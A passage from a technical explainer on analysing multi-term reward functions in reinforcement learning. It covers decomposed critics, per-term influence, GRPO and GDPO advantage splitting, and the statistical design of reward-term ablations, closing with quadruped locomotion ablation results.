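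SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a policy that follows high estimates will also follow those that are mistakenly high. When the critics estimate each reward term separately, SAC-D compares their totals and takes every term's value from the critic with the lower total. Suppose one critic values a move at 10 for delivery and −4 for safety, and the other values it at 8 and −1. Their totals are 6 and 7, so SAC-D uses 10 and −4. Taking the lower value for each term separately would give 8 and −4, a total of 4 that neither critic estimated.

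The outputs share most of their network, so an update that improves one output can make another worse. To limit this, MacGlashan and colleagues used conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method for learning several tasks at once. It reweights the terms' updates to help whichever term would otherwise improve least. In their runs, the terms with the largest errors usually got the smallest weights, which stopped one badly predicted term from disrupting the rest.

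The experiments compared SAC-D with SAC on eight simulated control tasks, with ten training runs each and the settings earlier researchers published for SAC. With CAGrad, SAC-D scored slightly higher than SAC overall, though its scores varied more. A naive version, without CAGrad and with a separate minimum for each term, did significantly worse than SAC.

SAC-D without CAGrad failed most clearly in Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where it did worse than every other method. Episodes in Ant rarely end early, so the critic had few examples of early endings and made large errors on them. In a version of Ant that never ended early, SAC-D and SAC performed about equally well. Adding CAGrad also fixed the problem, but it slowed training. On Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad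 ran 26.

Influence can only be as accurate as the component values used to compute it. MacGlashan and colleagues checked theirs in Lunar Lander by comparing each prediction with the reward that followed. The prediction for the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown while the actual discounted return kept rising. The simulator gives that reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in between, so they gave the critic no information about how close the reward was. Adding a timer to the observations raised the correlation between prediction and outcome at the end of successful landings from 0.52 to 0.996. This fault would have been harder to find in the composite value, since the predictions for most other terms were accurate.

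### From removing a term to measuring a slope

MacGlashan and colleagues start from the counterfactual a designer would most like to know. Let π*(s) be the action of the best policy for the full reward, and π*₋ᵢ(s) the action of the best policy for a reward without term i. The optimal influence of term i is the distance between them:

I*ᵢ(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖

Calculating this would mean training a new agent for every term. To avoid that, they keep the present policy's component values and ask only how its next improvement would differ:

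Iᵢ(s) = ‖argmaxₐ Q(s, a) − argmaxₐ Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Q₋ᵢ is the weighted sum of component values without term i, and argmaxₐ gives the action with the highest value. This method is fixed-policy removal, and it expresses the result as a distance between two actions.

Finding the best action in a continuous range is still expensive. Actor-critic training doesn't attempt it and takes a small step uphill instead, from the current action ā to ā + λ∇Q(s, ā). The gradient ∇Q is the slope of the estimate as the action changes, and λ is the size of the step. Using this step in both places makes ā cancel:

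Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖

The formula simplifies further. Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by wᵢQᵢ, the weighted value of the missing term, so

Iᵢ(s) = λ|wᵢ| ‖∇Qᵢ(s, ā)‖

A term's influence is therefore its weight times the steepness of its own value at the current action. To compare terms, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each influence by the sum of all the influences, which gives the *fractional influence* and removes λ.

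Take an agent with one motor and three reward terms, with the weights already included in the gradients:

| Term | Own gradient | Total gradient without it | Fractional influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | 50% |
| B | −1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| C | −3 | 3 | 37.5% |

The three gradients add up to zero, so the agent has no reason to change its action. The influences show how strongly each term pulls relative to the others, but not in which direction, because the formula uses only the length of each gradient. A designer who saw only 50%, 12.5% and 37.5% couldn't tell that B and C pull together against A.

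When the gradients cancel, no term's fractional influence can exceed one half, because the other terms' combined gradient must be equally large in the opposite direction. If only two terms depend on the action, each then has exactly half. A share above one half means that the action isn't at a peak of the total estimate, perhaps because the agent is still learning or because a motor has reached its limit.

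In the three-term illustration by MacGlashan and colleagues, term 3 has a nearly uniform value and therefore little influence, as the formula implies. They attribute term 1's low influence to term 2 outweighing it. That explanation can't hold for the raw influence, since term 2 doesn't appear in the formula for term 1. A steep term 2 can lower term 1's fractional influence by enlarging the total, or it can hold the action at a point where term 1 happens to be nearly flat. The action in the illustration also has to lie some way from the peak, because at the peak, with term 3 flat, terms 1 and 2 would have equal and opposite gradients and so the same influence.

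Suppose the delivery robot also sets its speed on the path. At the best speed, going slightly faster improves the time term at the same rate as it worsens the safety term, or another speed would be better. Time and safety therefore each have 50% of the influence, although their values on the path are −5 and −1. The delivery reward is 10 at any speed, so its influence is zero, but a robot trained without it would never leave its parking place. Influence measures how terms affect small adjustments to the agent's current behavior, so it does not capture the delivery reward's effect on whether the robot makes the trip at all.

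### What influence showed in simulated control tasks

In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues tracked fractional influence throughout training and averaged it over ten runs. The crash penalty's influence started high and then fell, suggesting that the agent first learned to avoid crashing. The landing reward had little influence on decisions at the start. The shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence to the end, and several other terms never had much.

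The charts by Juozapaitis and colleagues, who used a different algorithm, also show shaping terms dominating decisions. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the agent may rely too heavily on shaping, and that the terms without influence may be unnecessary or need more attention from the designer. Measuring influence can't show which is the case. Only retraining without a low-influence term would show whether it is dispensable. For example, the crash penalty had less influence once the agent could land, but an agent trained without it might never have learned to avoid crashing.

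Influence can also show when the dominant term changes within an episode. On one run through Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the term for moving forward dominated the penalty for falling except at two points. At the first, the robot was about to fall into a pit, and the forward term dominated again once the robot had steadied itself. After the second, an obstacle kept the robot from moving forward, and the penalty for falling kept it standing. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the agent may need more exploration if the obstacle is passable.

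Their strongest evidence comes from acting on a diagnosis in the same task. A robot that moves at random is far more likely to fall than to walk, so it learns about the penalty for falling well before it learns about the reward for moving forward. Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than the forward reward. The agent often stood still, and it predicted a forward reward close to zero, consistent with continuing to stand still. As the agent improved, the forward reward became more influential than the penalty.

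MacGlashan and colleagues then cut the weight on the falling penalty to 0.01 and raised it towards 1 during training. Over ten runs, these agents learned faster and made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps than agents with a constant weight of 1. This supports the claim that the penalty had been limiting exploration. It doesn't show that the agent would be better off without the penalty, because the weight returned to its normal value, and SAC-D eventually learns good policies in this task even with a constant weight. Forward progress is also one of the reward terms, so one might expect it to rise when a competing term is weakened.

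The paper describes the weight as close to 1 after a million steps, but its formula and constants would bring the weight above 0.99 in fewer than 7,000 steps. The schedule is therefore worth checking before repeating the experiment.

### Why dropping a term from old estimates can mislead

Influence depends on component values calculated as if the agent will keep its current policy. This can give the wrong answer, as a two-step choice shows. At the start, the agent can choose R, which ends the episode, or L, which leads to a choice between x and y. Each outcome has two reward terms, and later rewards are not discounted.

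| Route | Term 1 | Term 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| L, then x | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| L, then y | 6 | −2 | 4 |

The agent trained on both terms chooses L and then x, for a total of 7. Its component values for L are 4 for term 1 and 3 for term 2, because it plans to choose x next. If the designer drops term 2 from these estimates, L is worth 4 and R is worth 5, so fixed-policy removal predicts that the agent will switch to R.

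An agent trained only on term 1 would choose y after L and earn 6, which is better than the 5 from R, so it would still open with L. By the optimal-policy definition, term 2 therefore has no influence on the opening move, whereas the estimates from the old policy suggest that term 2 decides that move.

Dropping a term from the agent's estimates can also hide its influence. If R gave 4 on term 2 instead of 1, the agent trained on both terms would choose R for a total of 9. Dropping term 2 from its estimates would leave R ahead of L by 5 to 4, so the term would seem irrelevant to the choice. But L followed by y would still be the best route without term 2, so an agent retrained without it would switch to L.

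In both cases the old estimates are accurate for the policy that produced them. They are wrong once term 2 is removed, because the removal changes the choice between x and y, and that changes the value of L. Updating the later choice and then recalculating the value of L would correct the error here. In a longer task, each correction could change other choices, and repeating the process until no choice changes amounts to training the agent again.

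### Reward terms in updates without a Q-function

MacGlashan and colleagues note that influence requires a Q-function, and that component values are less closely linked to decisions when an algorithm improves its policy directly from the rewards it collects. Such algorithms usually use each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average from that state. Training makes actions with positive advantages more likely.

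Advantages can also be split by reward term. In *Humanoid Whole-Body Locomotion on Narrow Terrain via Dynamic Balance and Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) used a 20-term reward to train a humanoid robot to walk along paths 25 cm wide. Their network predicts the expected return from each state separately for each term, and the training algorithm adds these predictions to calculate the advantage. The separate predictions are meant to improve learning, since a single prediction of the total tends to miss changes in small terms. They could also show which terms made an action look better than expected. Unlike a Q-function, they can't be used to evaluate actions the robot hasn't tried.

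Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for language models, needs no value predictions at all. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives a total reward. GRPO then compares each answer j with its group:

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean of r) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each term i has its own part of the advantage:

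Aᵢⱼ = (rᵢⱼ − mean of rᵢ) / σ

These parts add up exactly to Aⱼ. For example, suppose a model writes four answers and earns one point for accuracy and one for using the required format:

| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Total | Advantage from accuracy | Advantage from format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.87 | 0 |

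The format term contributes 4 of the 6 points, a return share of 67%, but it has no effect on the advantages because, like the uptime bonus, it adds the same amount to every option. The update would be the same whether the term added a hundred points to every answer or none.

This holds only for this group of answers. Earlier in training, when the model still made formatting mistakes, the format term would have given some answers higher scores than others, and it would do so again if the mistakes returned. A term that contributes nothing to current updates may be why the model learned the behaviour, and may also keep the model from losing it.

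Dividing by σ makes each term's part of the advantage depend on the other terms in a way that its influence does not. A term that varies a lot raises σ and shrinks every other term's part. When only one term varies within a group, its weight has no effect. For example, if every answer to a hard question is wrong but some are short enough to earn a length bonus, halving the bonus halves both the reward differences and σ, so the advantages don't change. The weights in a reward formula are therefore a poor guide to how strongly each term pulls on updates.

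### Normalising each reward separately

Adding the rewards before comparing answers can also hide differences between the answers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer passes neither test and the other passes one, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It assigns the same advantages if the other answer passes both, although passing both is a much clearer success.

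Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) instead compares the answers on each reward separately, using that reward's mean and standard deviation. It then adds up the results, applying any weights at this stage. When the second answer passes both tests, the advantages become −1.41 and +1.41. Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, training occasionally failed.

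GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, preserves fewer distinctions than Liu and colleagues suggest. They describe three answers that each pass one of two tests, with scores of 1, 1, 0 on the first test and 0, 0, 1 on the second. GRPO gives all three answers an advantage of zero, and the paper states that GDPO wouldn't. But with equal weights, GDPO also gives them zero. Each answer's second score is 1 minus its first, so the normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel when GDPO adds them.

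In their experiments, GDPO did better than GRPO on most measures. They trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format, and averaged the results over five runs. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on a tool-use benchmark rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. Removing the division by σ from GRPO also keeps some of the distinctions that GRPO loses, but the model trained this way never learned the format.

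They also trained three models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. The largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a mathematics competition, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO kept nearly all of its accuracy while cutting overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

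The length reward was much easier to earn than the accuracy reward. With both GRPO and GDPO, the models earned it almost fully within about 100 training steps, while accuracy dropped. Reducing the length reward's weight had little effect. For a 7-billion-parameter model, halving it changed the proportion of overlong AIME answers by 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and 0.6 with GDPO. One likely reason is that once nearly all answers are short enough, all the answers within most groups get the same length reward, so the length term doesn't affect the updates from those groups at any weight.

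Giving the length reward only for correct answers did work. With GDPO, this raised the same model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports the opposite result for separate normalisation. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with reward signals for correctness, grounding in the retrieved text, search cost, redundancy and the actions taken. He tried four versions of a method that normalised each signal within the group, and none did better than combining the signals into one number before normalising. Verma distinguishes his method from Liu and colleagues', although both start by normalising each reward separately.

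He blames correlations between the signals. A model that searches thoroughly tends to answer correctly but also to incur larger search penalties, so normalising the accuracy rewards and penalties separately can make them cancel. Suppose the two correct answers in the group of four above each incur a search penalty of 0.2. Adding the rewards first gives totals of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.8, and GRPO still favours the correct answers as strongly as before. Normalising each reward separately stretches the small penalty to the same scale as the accuracy reward. With equal weights, the two cancel completely and the model learns nothing from the group.

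Correlation alone doesn't cause this. Signals that rise together, such as correctness and grounding, would reinforce each other, and a much smaller weight on the penalty would let accuracy dominate again. Verma also diagnoses the four failures without giving scores, and one run ended when it ran out of memory, so his results don't isolate the cause. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train another agent that answers questions by searching, so the difficulty may lie in Verma's particular rewards rather than in search tasks generally.

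Both accounts describe success with secondary rewards that depend on correctness. Verma's more successful agent used a combined reward in which good search behaviour counted for more when the answer was right, similar to the conditional length reward that Liu and colleagues found effective. Such a reward is not a plain sum of separate signals. If the designer removes the accuracy check from the conditional length reward, the length term changes too, because it then rewards short answers even when they are wrong.

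## Removing a term and retraining: how to design the test

A retraining ablation estimates a term's *leave-one-out effect*, which is the performance of agents trained on every term minus the performance of agents trained without that one:

Lᵢ = P(all terms) − P(all terms except i)

Here P is the performance measure, averaged over training runs. A positive effect means that the term helps. The delivery robot's safety term has an effect of 0.3 undamaged deliveries, and one training run per reward is enough to find it because that robot always learns its best option. Most agents don't learn their best option every time, and their results vary from run to run. The results also depend on how the designer removes the term, what else changes with it and when training stops.

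### From the performance measure to the interval

The designer should choose the performance measure before training any agents. Removing a term can improve one outcome and worsen another, as happened with the tool-argument reward in *Synthesize and Reward*, so someone who chooses the measure afterwards can make the same term look useful or harmful. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends choosing one primary measure and a few secondary ones, and reporting them all regardless of the results.

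The next step is to set the term's weight to zero, change nothing else, and check whether another part of the setup still gives the agent the same incentive. If crashing ends an episode, an agent without a crash penalty still loses the reward it could have earned afterwards. Likewise, a language model trained without an accuracy reward is still rewarded for accuracy if its length bonus goes only to correct answers.

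Both groups of agents then need the same starting point, training settings and amount of experience. For a language model, the starting point is the model before reinforcement learning. If the designer took an agent that had already learned from the full reward and continued training it without the term, the test would show whether the agent forgets what the term taught it.

Each reward needs several training runs with different *random seeds*, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory actions. Krishnamachari warns against treating observations within a run as independent. If ten trained robots each make 1,000 test deliveries, they provide ten independent data points, not 10,000, because all of one robot's deliveries depend on what that robot learned. The designer should therefore average the results within each run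 before comparing rewards.

Pairing the runs can reduce the noise. Krishnamachari suggests generating external events in advance and replaying them for both systems, with separate random numbers for each system's own choices. Otherwise, one extra random choice by one system would change every later event. Each pair of delivery robots would get the same parcels and traffic. His example compares two fixed rules for scheduling computer jobs. Pairing will probably help less here, because agents with different rewards soon behave differently and learn from different experience.

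The report should give the effect, its interval and the number of runs, including runs that failed. If removing a term makes two of ten runs collapse, leaving those two out would hide the term's main benefit. Krishnamachari advises writing down the exclusion rules beforehand and never excluding a run because of its score.

### What takes the term's place

Setting the weight to zero deletes the term. A designer could also replace its value with a constant, shuffle its values between episodes, or substitute random numbers. All of these break the link between the agent's behaviour and the term, but they can affect training differently.

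A constant does not change the ranking of options that all last equally long, which is why the uptime bonus made no difference to the delivery robot. But when the agent's actions can end the episode, a positive constant rewards delay, and a negative one rewards ending the episode quickly, even by crashing. At γ = 0.95, one point per step is worth 20 to an agent that never finishes and only 2.85 to one that finishes in three steps.

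Replacing a term with shuffled or random values adds noise, which can make training worse even if the original term contributed nothing. In the earlier GRPO example, answers 1 and 4 are correct, and the format term is equal for all four answers, so it doesn't affect the advantages. If the designer instead gives out two format points at random and they go to answers 1 and 2, the totals become 2, 1, 0 and 1, and the advantages become +1.22, 0, −1.22 and 0. Answer 4 is correct but now has the same advantage as answer 2, which is wrong. If accuracy fell as a result, the designer might wrongly conclude that the format term had been helping.

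Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, shows how much the type of removal can affect a result. He simulated people choosing repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs, then trained neural networks to predict their choices from earlier choices and rewards. His ablations removed reward information from the predictors' inputs, not terms from a training reward. But because Xie knew the exact rule behind the simulated choices, he could apply some of the same changes to the rule itself.

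He measured the increase in prediction error in nats, where an increase of 1 nat means that the probability assigned to the actual choice falls by a factor of about 2.7. In one version of the task, the simulated people relied only on past rewards, apart from some random choices. In that version, replacing each person's rewards with someone else's raised the error of the known rule by 2.060 nats. Replacing them with a constant of 50 raised it by 1.043 nats, about half as much, although the rule and the choices were the same.

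The neural networks differed even in which change harmed them more. Deleting the rewards harmed a Transformer more than swapping them between people did (0.220 against 0.094 nats), while the reverse was true for a fine-tuned Llama model (0.152 against 0.206). Deletion also raised the Transformer's error by 0.257 nats in data where rewards had no influence on the choices. This may be because deleting rewards shifts the position of everything that remains in the input.

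A Llama model trained without any reward information had an error only 0.083 nats higher than one trained with rewards. Swapping the rewards given to the second model raised its error by 0.194 nats. The model trained without rewards could still use past choices, which partly reflect past rewards. Xie concludes that such operations are "not interchangeable definitions of ablation".

Deleting the reward term is the sensible default because a designer would do the same to simplify the reward. Shuffling the term's values can serve as an additional check. If agents do just as well with shuffled values as with the original ones, the term's link to behaviour probably wasn't helping them.

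### Keeping or retuning the other weights

The designer must also decide whether to adjust the remaining weights. With half the usual weight on safety, the delivery robot takes the street and makes 0.6 undamaged deliveries. Removing the time term then brings the total reward to 27 for the street and 29.5 for the path, so the robot takes the path and its performance rises to 0.9. The time term's leave-one-out effect is −0.3, so the term appears harmful.

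Lowering the time term's weight from 1 to 0.8 would have been enough. The street would score 25.4 and the path 25.5, so the robot would take the path and again make 0.9 undamaged deliveries. Because the problem was the term's weight, the best robot with a time term performs as well as the best robot without one, and the term's effect after retuning is zero.

Keeping the other weights fixed shows the effect of deleting one term from the current reward. To find out whether any reward made from the remaining terms could do as well, the designer has to retune their weights. Removing the robot's safety term still lowers undamaged deliveries by 0.3 after retuning, because no other term gives a higher reward for taking the path.

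Retuning is fair only if both versions get the same number of tuning attempts. Designers have often already spent a long time tuning the full reward, so a version with a term missing may do badly just because it hasn't been tuned. Krishnamachari also advises researchers to tune a method on one set of test conditions and report results on another. For an ablation, this means choosing the weights with one set of seeds and scenarios, then running the final comparison with new ones.

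### Keeping or restoring the scale of the reward

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying an entire reward by a positive constant never changes which policies are best. But many algorithms add an entropy bonus for random behaviour, and if the bonus's weight is fixed, the scale of the reward does affect which policies are best. Removing a term can then change the agent's behaviour by making the rest of the reward stronger or weaker relative to the bonus.

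For a single choice, the policy that maximises the expected reward plus α times the entropy picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(total reward / α). The delivery robot would behave as follows:

| Reward | α | Street | Path | Stay | Undamaged deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 2 | 24% | 67% | 9% | 0.75 |
| Without time | 2 | 8% | 91% | 1% | 0.87 |
| Without time | 5 | 24% | 65% | 11% | 0.73 |

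Without an entropy bonus, the time term has no effect on performance. With a bonus of α = 2, removing the time term appears to help, because the path's lead over the street grows from 2 points to 5 and the robot chooses less randomly. Raising α to 5 restores the original ratio of lead to bonus, and the improvement disappears.

Language models usually have a KL penalty instead, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, write the penalty for each token as

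β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the penalty's strength. The best policy under this penalty gives each complete answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward / β).

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a good answer or a bad one, β is 1, and each of two reward terms gives the good answer one extra point. With both terms, the best policy gives the good answer 88% of the time. Removing either term lowers this to 73%, which makes that term look important even though the other favours the same answer. Doubling the weight of the remaining term restores the 88%.

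No single way of restoring the scale is correct, because removing a term widens some differences between options and narrows others. The designer could match the standard deviation of the total reward across the starting policy's behaviour, or adjust β until both models end up equally far from the reference model. GRPO does something similar automatically when it divides by the standard deviation within each group. Reporting the effect both with and without rescaling is safest, since a designer who simply deletes the term will get the unscaled result.

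### Stopping at a fixed budget or at convergence

Some terms help an agent learn without changing what it should eventually do. The clearest case is *potential-based shaping*, the reward F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the first section, where Φ is called the *potential*. Over three steps, all but the first and last potentials cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

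After n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) is zero at the end if Φ is set to zero in every final state. In both cases the total reduces to −Φ(s₀).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the term lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same. The agent also can't gain by going in circles. Single steps around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but the shaping rewards over the whole task add up to −Φ(s₀). Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures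 to rewards without this form, and showed that any such reward can lead to a worse policy in some environments.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies shaping to electronic circuit design, gives a version of this proof and claims that the optimal policy stays the same. But it also notes that the remaining shaping reward depends on the finished layout, which the agent chooses. If finished layouts differ in potential, the shaping term can change which one is best, and removing it can have a lasting effect.

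When the conditions do hold, removing the term is equivalent to changing the agent's initial Q-values. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with the shaping reward makes the same updates as an agent without it that starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s). With the usual rules for choosing actions, the two agents behave identically. The proof covers agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the result extends to neural networks.

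Suppose an agent in a corridor of ten cells earns a reward only at the far end. With simple Q-learning and all estimates starting at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the last cell. Each further success passes the value back by about one cell, so the agent needs around ten successes before its estimates favor moving forward from the first cell. If Φ equals the true value of each cell, the agent only needs to try each move once to learn which is better.

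A test that stops after five successes would show a large benefit from the shaping term. After enough training, both agents would walk straight to the reward and the effect would be zero. A poorly chosen Φ could even make the early effect negative, since the speed of learning depends on the potential (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

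Designers with a fixed training budget need the result at that budget. Those who want to know whether a term changes the final behaviour need to train for longer and ideally report performance at several points chosen in advance. The effect of removing a shaping term may never vanish in practice, because an agent that rarely reaches the goal without shaping can get stuck on a poor policy.

### How many runs are enough

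A few runs can produce a convincing difference where none exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their seed. Splitting the runs into two groups of five and comparing the groups with a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to make that split, so some will produce very different groups by chance. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports p = 0.031 from five runs each of two algorithms that in fact performed the same.

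The number of runs should follow from the smallest effect the designer wants to detect. For two independent groups, the standard approximation is

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (s / Δ)²

Here n is the number of runs per reward, s is the standard deviation across seeds, and Δ is the smallest effect of interest. The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 is for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size Δ.

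With a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 10 or 11 runs per reward. Detecting a 2-point effect takes about 63, since halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when groups are small. With five runs per reward, the test would need a true effect of about 8 points to reach 80% power.

Krishnamachari gives the corresponding formula for paired runs, n ≈ 8 / (Δ / s)², where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If results within a pair are uncorrelated, the formula gives the same number of runs as before. If they have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 2-point effect takes only about 32 pairs. A small pilot can show whether pairing achieves this.

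Testing several terms raises the risk of a false alarm. If none of 20 terms has any effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of finding at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the designer needs more runs to keep 80% power. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the runs per reward are approximately:

| True effect | One term | Four terms | Twenty terms |
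|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10–11 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 points | 63 | 90 | 120 |

Testing for 2-point effects in a four-term reward would take 450 runs, with 90 for each removed term and 90 for the full reward. A twenty-term reward would take 2,520 runs.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects counted as significant. Krishnamachari recommends it when researchers test many things and want to know which ones matter. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. The largest p-value that falls within its limit counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2 for four terms, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three terms pass, while only the first two would pass under Bonferroni.

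Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. This suits ablations because removing a term can make training more erratic. Krishnamachari treats ten runs as a practical minimum and 30 as comfortable. He often prefers bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. With fewer than about eight runs, these intervals tend to be too narrow, so he prefers intervals based on the t-distribution if the results are roughly normal.

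He also advises reporting the size of the effect and its confidence interval before the p-value. With ten runs per reward, a standard deviation of 4 and a measured effect of 5 points, the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8. The term almost certainly helps, but the benefit could be trivial or large.

### When the test finds no difference

A result that isn't significant may mean that the term has no effect or that the test was too weak to find one. To show that a term makes no practical difference, the designer has to decide beforehand how small an effect would be negligible, say 2 points either way. The whole confidence interval for the effect then has to lie between −2 and +2. An interval from −1 to +1.5 would support dropping the term, but one from −6 to +7 would be too wide to show whether the effect is negligible.

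Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models*, ran an ablation that is easy to misread in this way. They describe a reward with four terms, for correctness, efficiency, reflection and diversity of tool use. But they never trained a model on it or calculated its value. The terms existed only as instructions in the prompt of a fixed model, which answered 100 reasoning questions under each version:

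| Version of the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All four terms | 73% |
| Without efficiency | 75% |
| Without reflection | 71% |
| Without diversity | 71% |
| Correctness only | 73% |

Yu and colleagues report that removing a term changed accuracy by at most 4 points, but that is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the table. No version differed from the full prompt by more than 2 points. They conclude that no single term is essential at the prompt level on these questions, but each score has a margin of error of about 8.7 points, so the results are also consistent with effects of several points in either direction. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power would take about 7,700 questions per version if each version had its own random sample of questions. Comparing the versions' answers to the same questions could reduce that number.

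The choice of measure is another weakness. The questions didn't involve tools, so they couldn't test a reward for varied tool use, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A reward for efficiency should mainly affect the length of the model's work, which accuracy doesn't measure.

The model's scores also drifted between sessions. In a later experiment, it scored 81% on the same questions with a single attempt, about 7 points higher than before. That much drift could easily create or hide a 2-point effect if the versions ran at different times. Krishnamachari's remedy is to run the versions side by side in random order, so that drift affects them all equally. Even then, the experiment would only show how a fixed model responds to different instructions, because no model was trained on a reward with a term missing.

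## What removing reward terms has shown in robots and language models

Researchers have removed reward terms from the training of walking robots and of language models that reason about science and mathematics. In both fields, a term often improved one measure but left another unchanged or made it worse. Few of these tests repeated training enough times to detect small effects, and three of the papers make claims that their own tables contradict.

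### Penalties and their coefficients

The reward function for a walking robot usually gives points for moving as commanded and subtracts points for effort, jerky movement and collisions. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, tested how much such terms affect ANYmal, a four-legged robot they trained in simulation to cross an obstacle course. They removed eleven terms one at a time and trained each version for 5,000 iterations. The full reward formula is in the paper's supplementary material.

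They judged each version by the percentage of robots that completed the course, a course score, and the average squared torque of successful robots, a rough measure of energy use. The course score starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 for each second the robot finishes early or late and by 0.1 for each trip or failed obstacle. A robot that doesn't finish scores 0. To measure normal variation, they trained four robots on the full reward and calculated a 90% prediction interval, which should contain the result of one more such run nine times out of ten. They give a single value for each ablation.

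| Term removed | Completed course | Course score | Squared torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (90% interval) | 87.3% or more | 0.73–0.97 | 14,526–15,990 |
| Action rate | 0.2% | 0.00 | 16,136 |
| Torque | 1.2% | 0.00 | 31,588 |
| Collision | 44.9% | 0.43 | 17,535 |
| Feet air time | 60.2% | 0.60 | 14,314 |
| Trotting | 65.8% | 0.47 | 14,300 |
| Body rotation | 79.1% | 0.62 | 15,970 |
| All feet in the air | 83.4% | 0.67 | 14,899 |
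| Joint error | 83.6% | 0.81 | 15,953 |
| Torque variation | 89.5% | 0.80 | 14,996 |
| Joint acceleration | 92.0% | 0.81 | 16,677 |
| Stumbling | 92.8% | 0.85 | 16,148 |

Removing either the torque penalty or the action-rate penalty meant that hardly any robot finished the obstacle course, although neither term rewards progress along it. The torque penalty discourages strong joint acceleration, and the action-rate penalty discourages commands that differ sharply from the previous ones. The rewards for trotting and long strides apply only on flat ground, yet removing either one cut the completion rate to about 60–66%.

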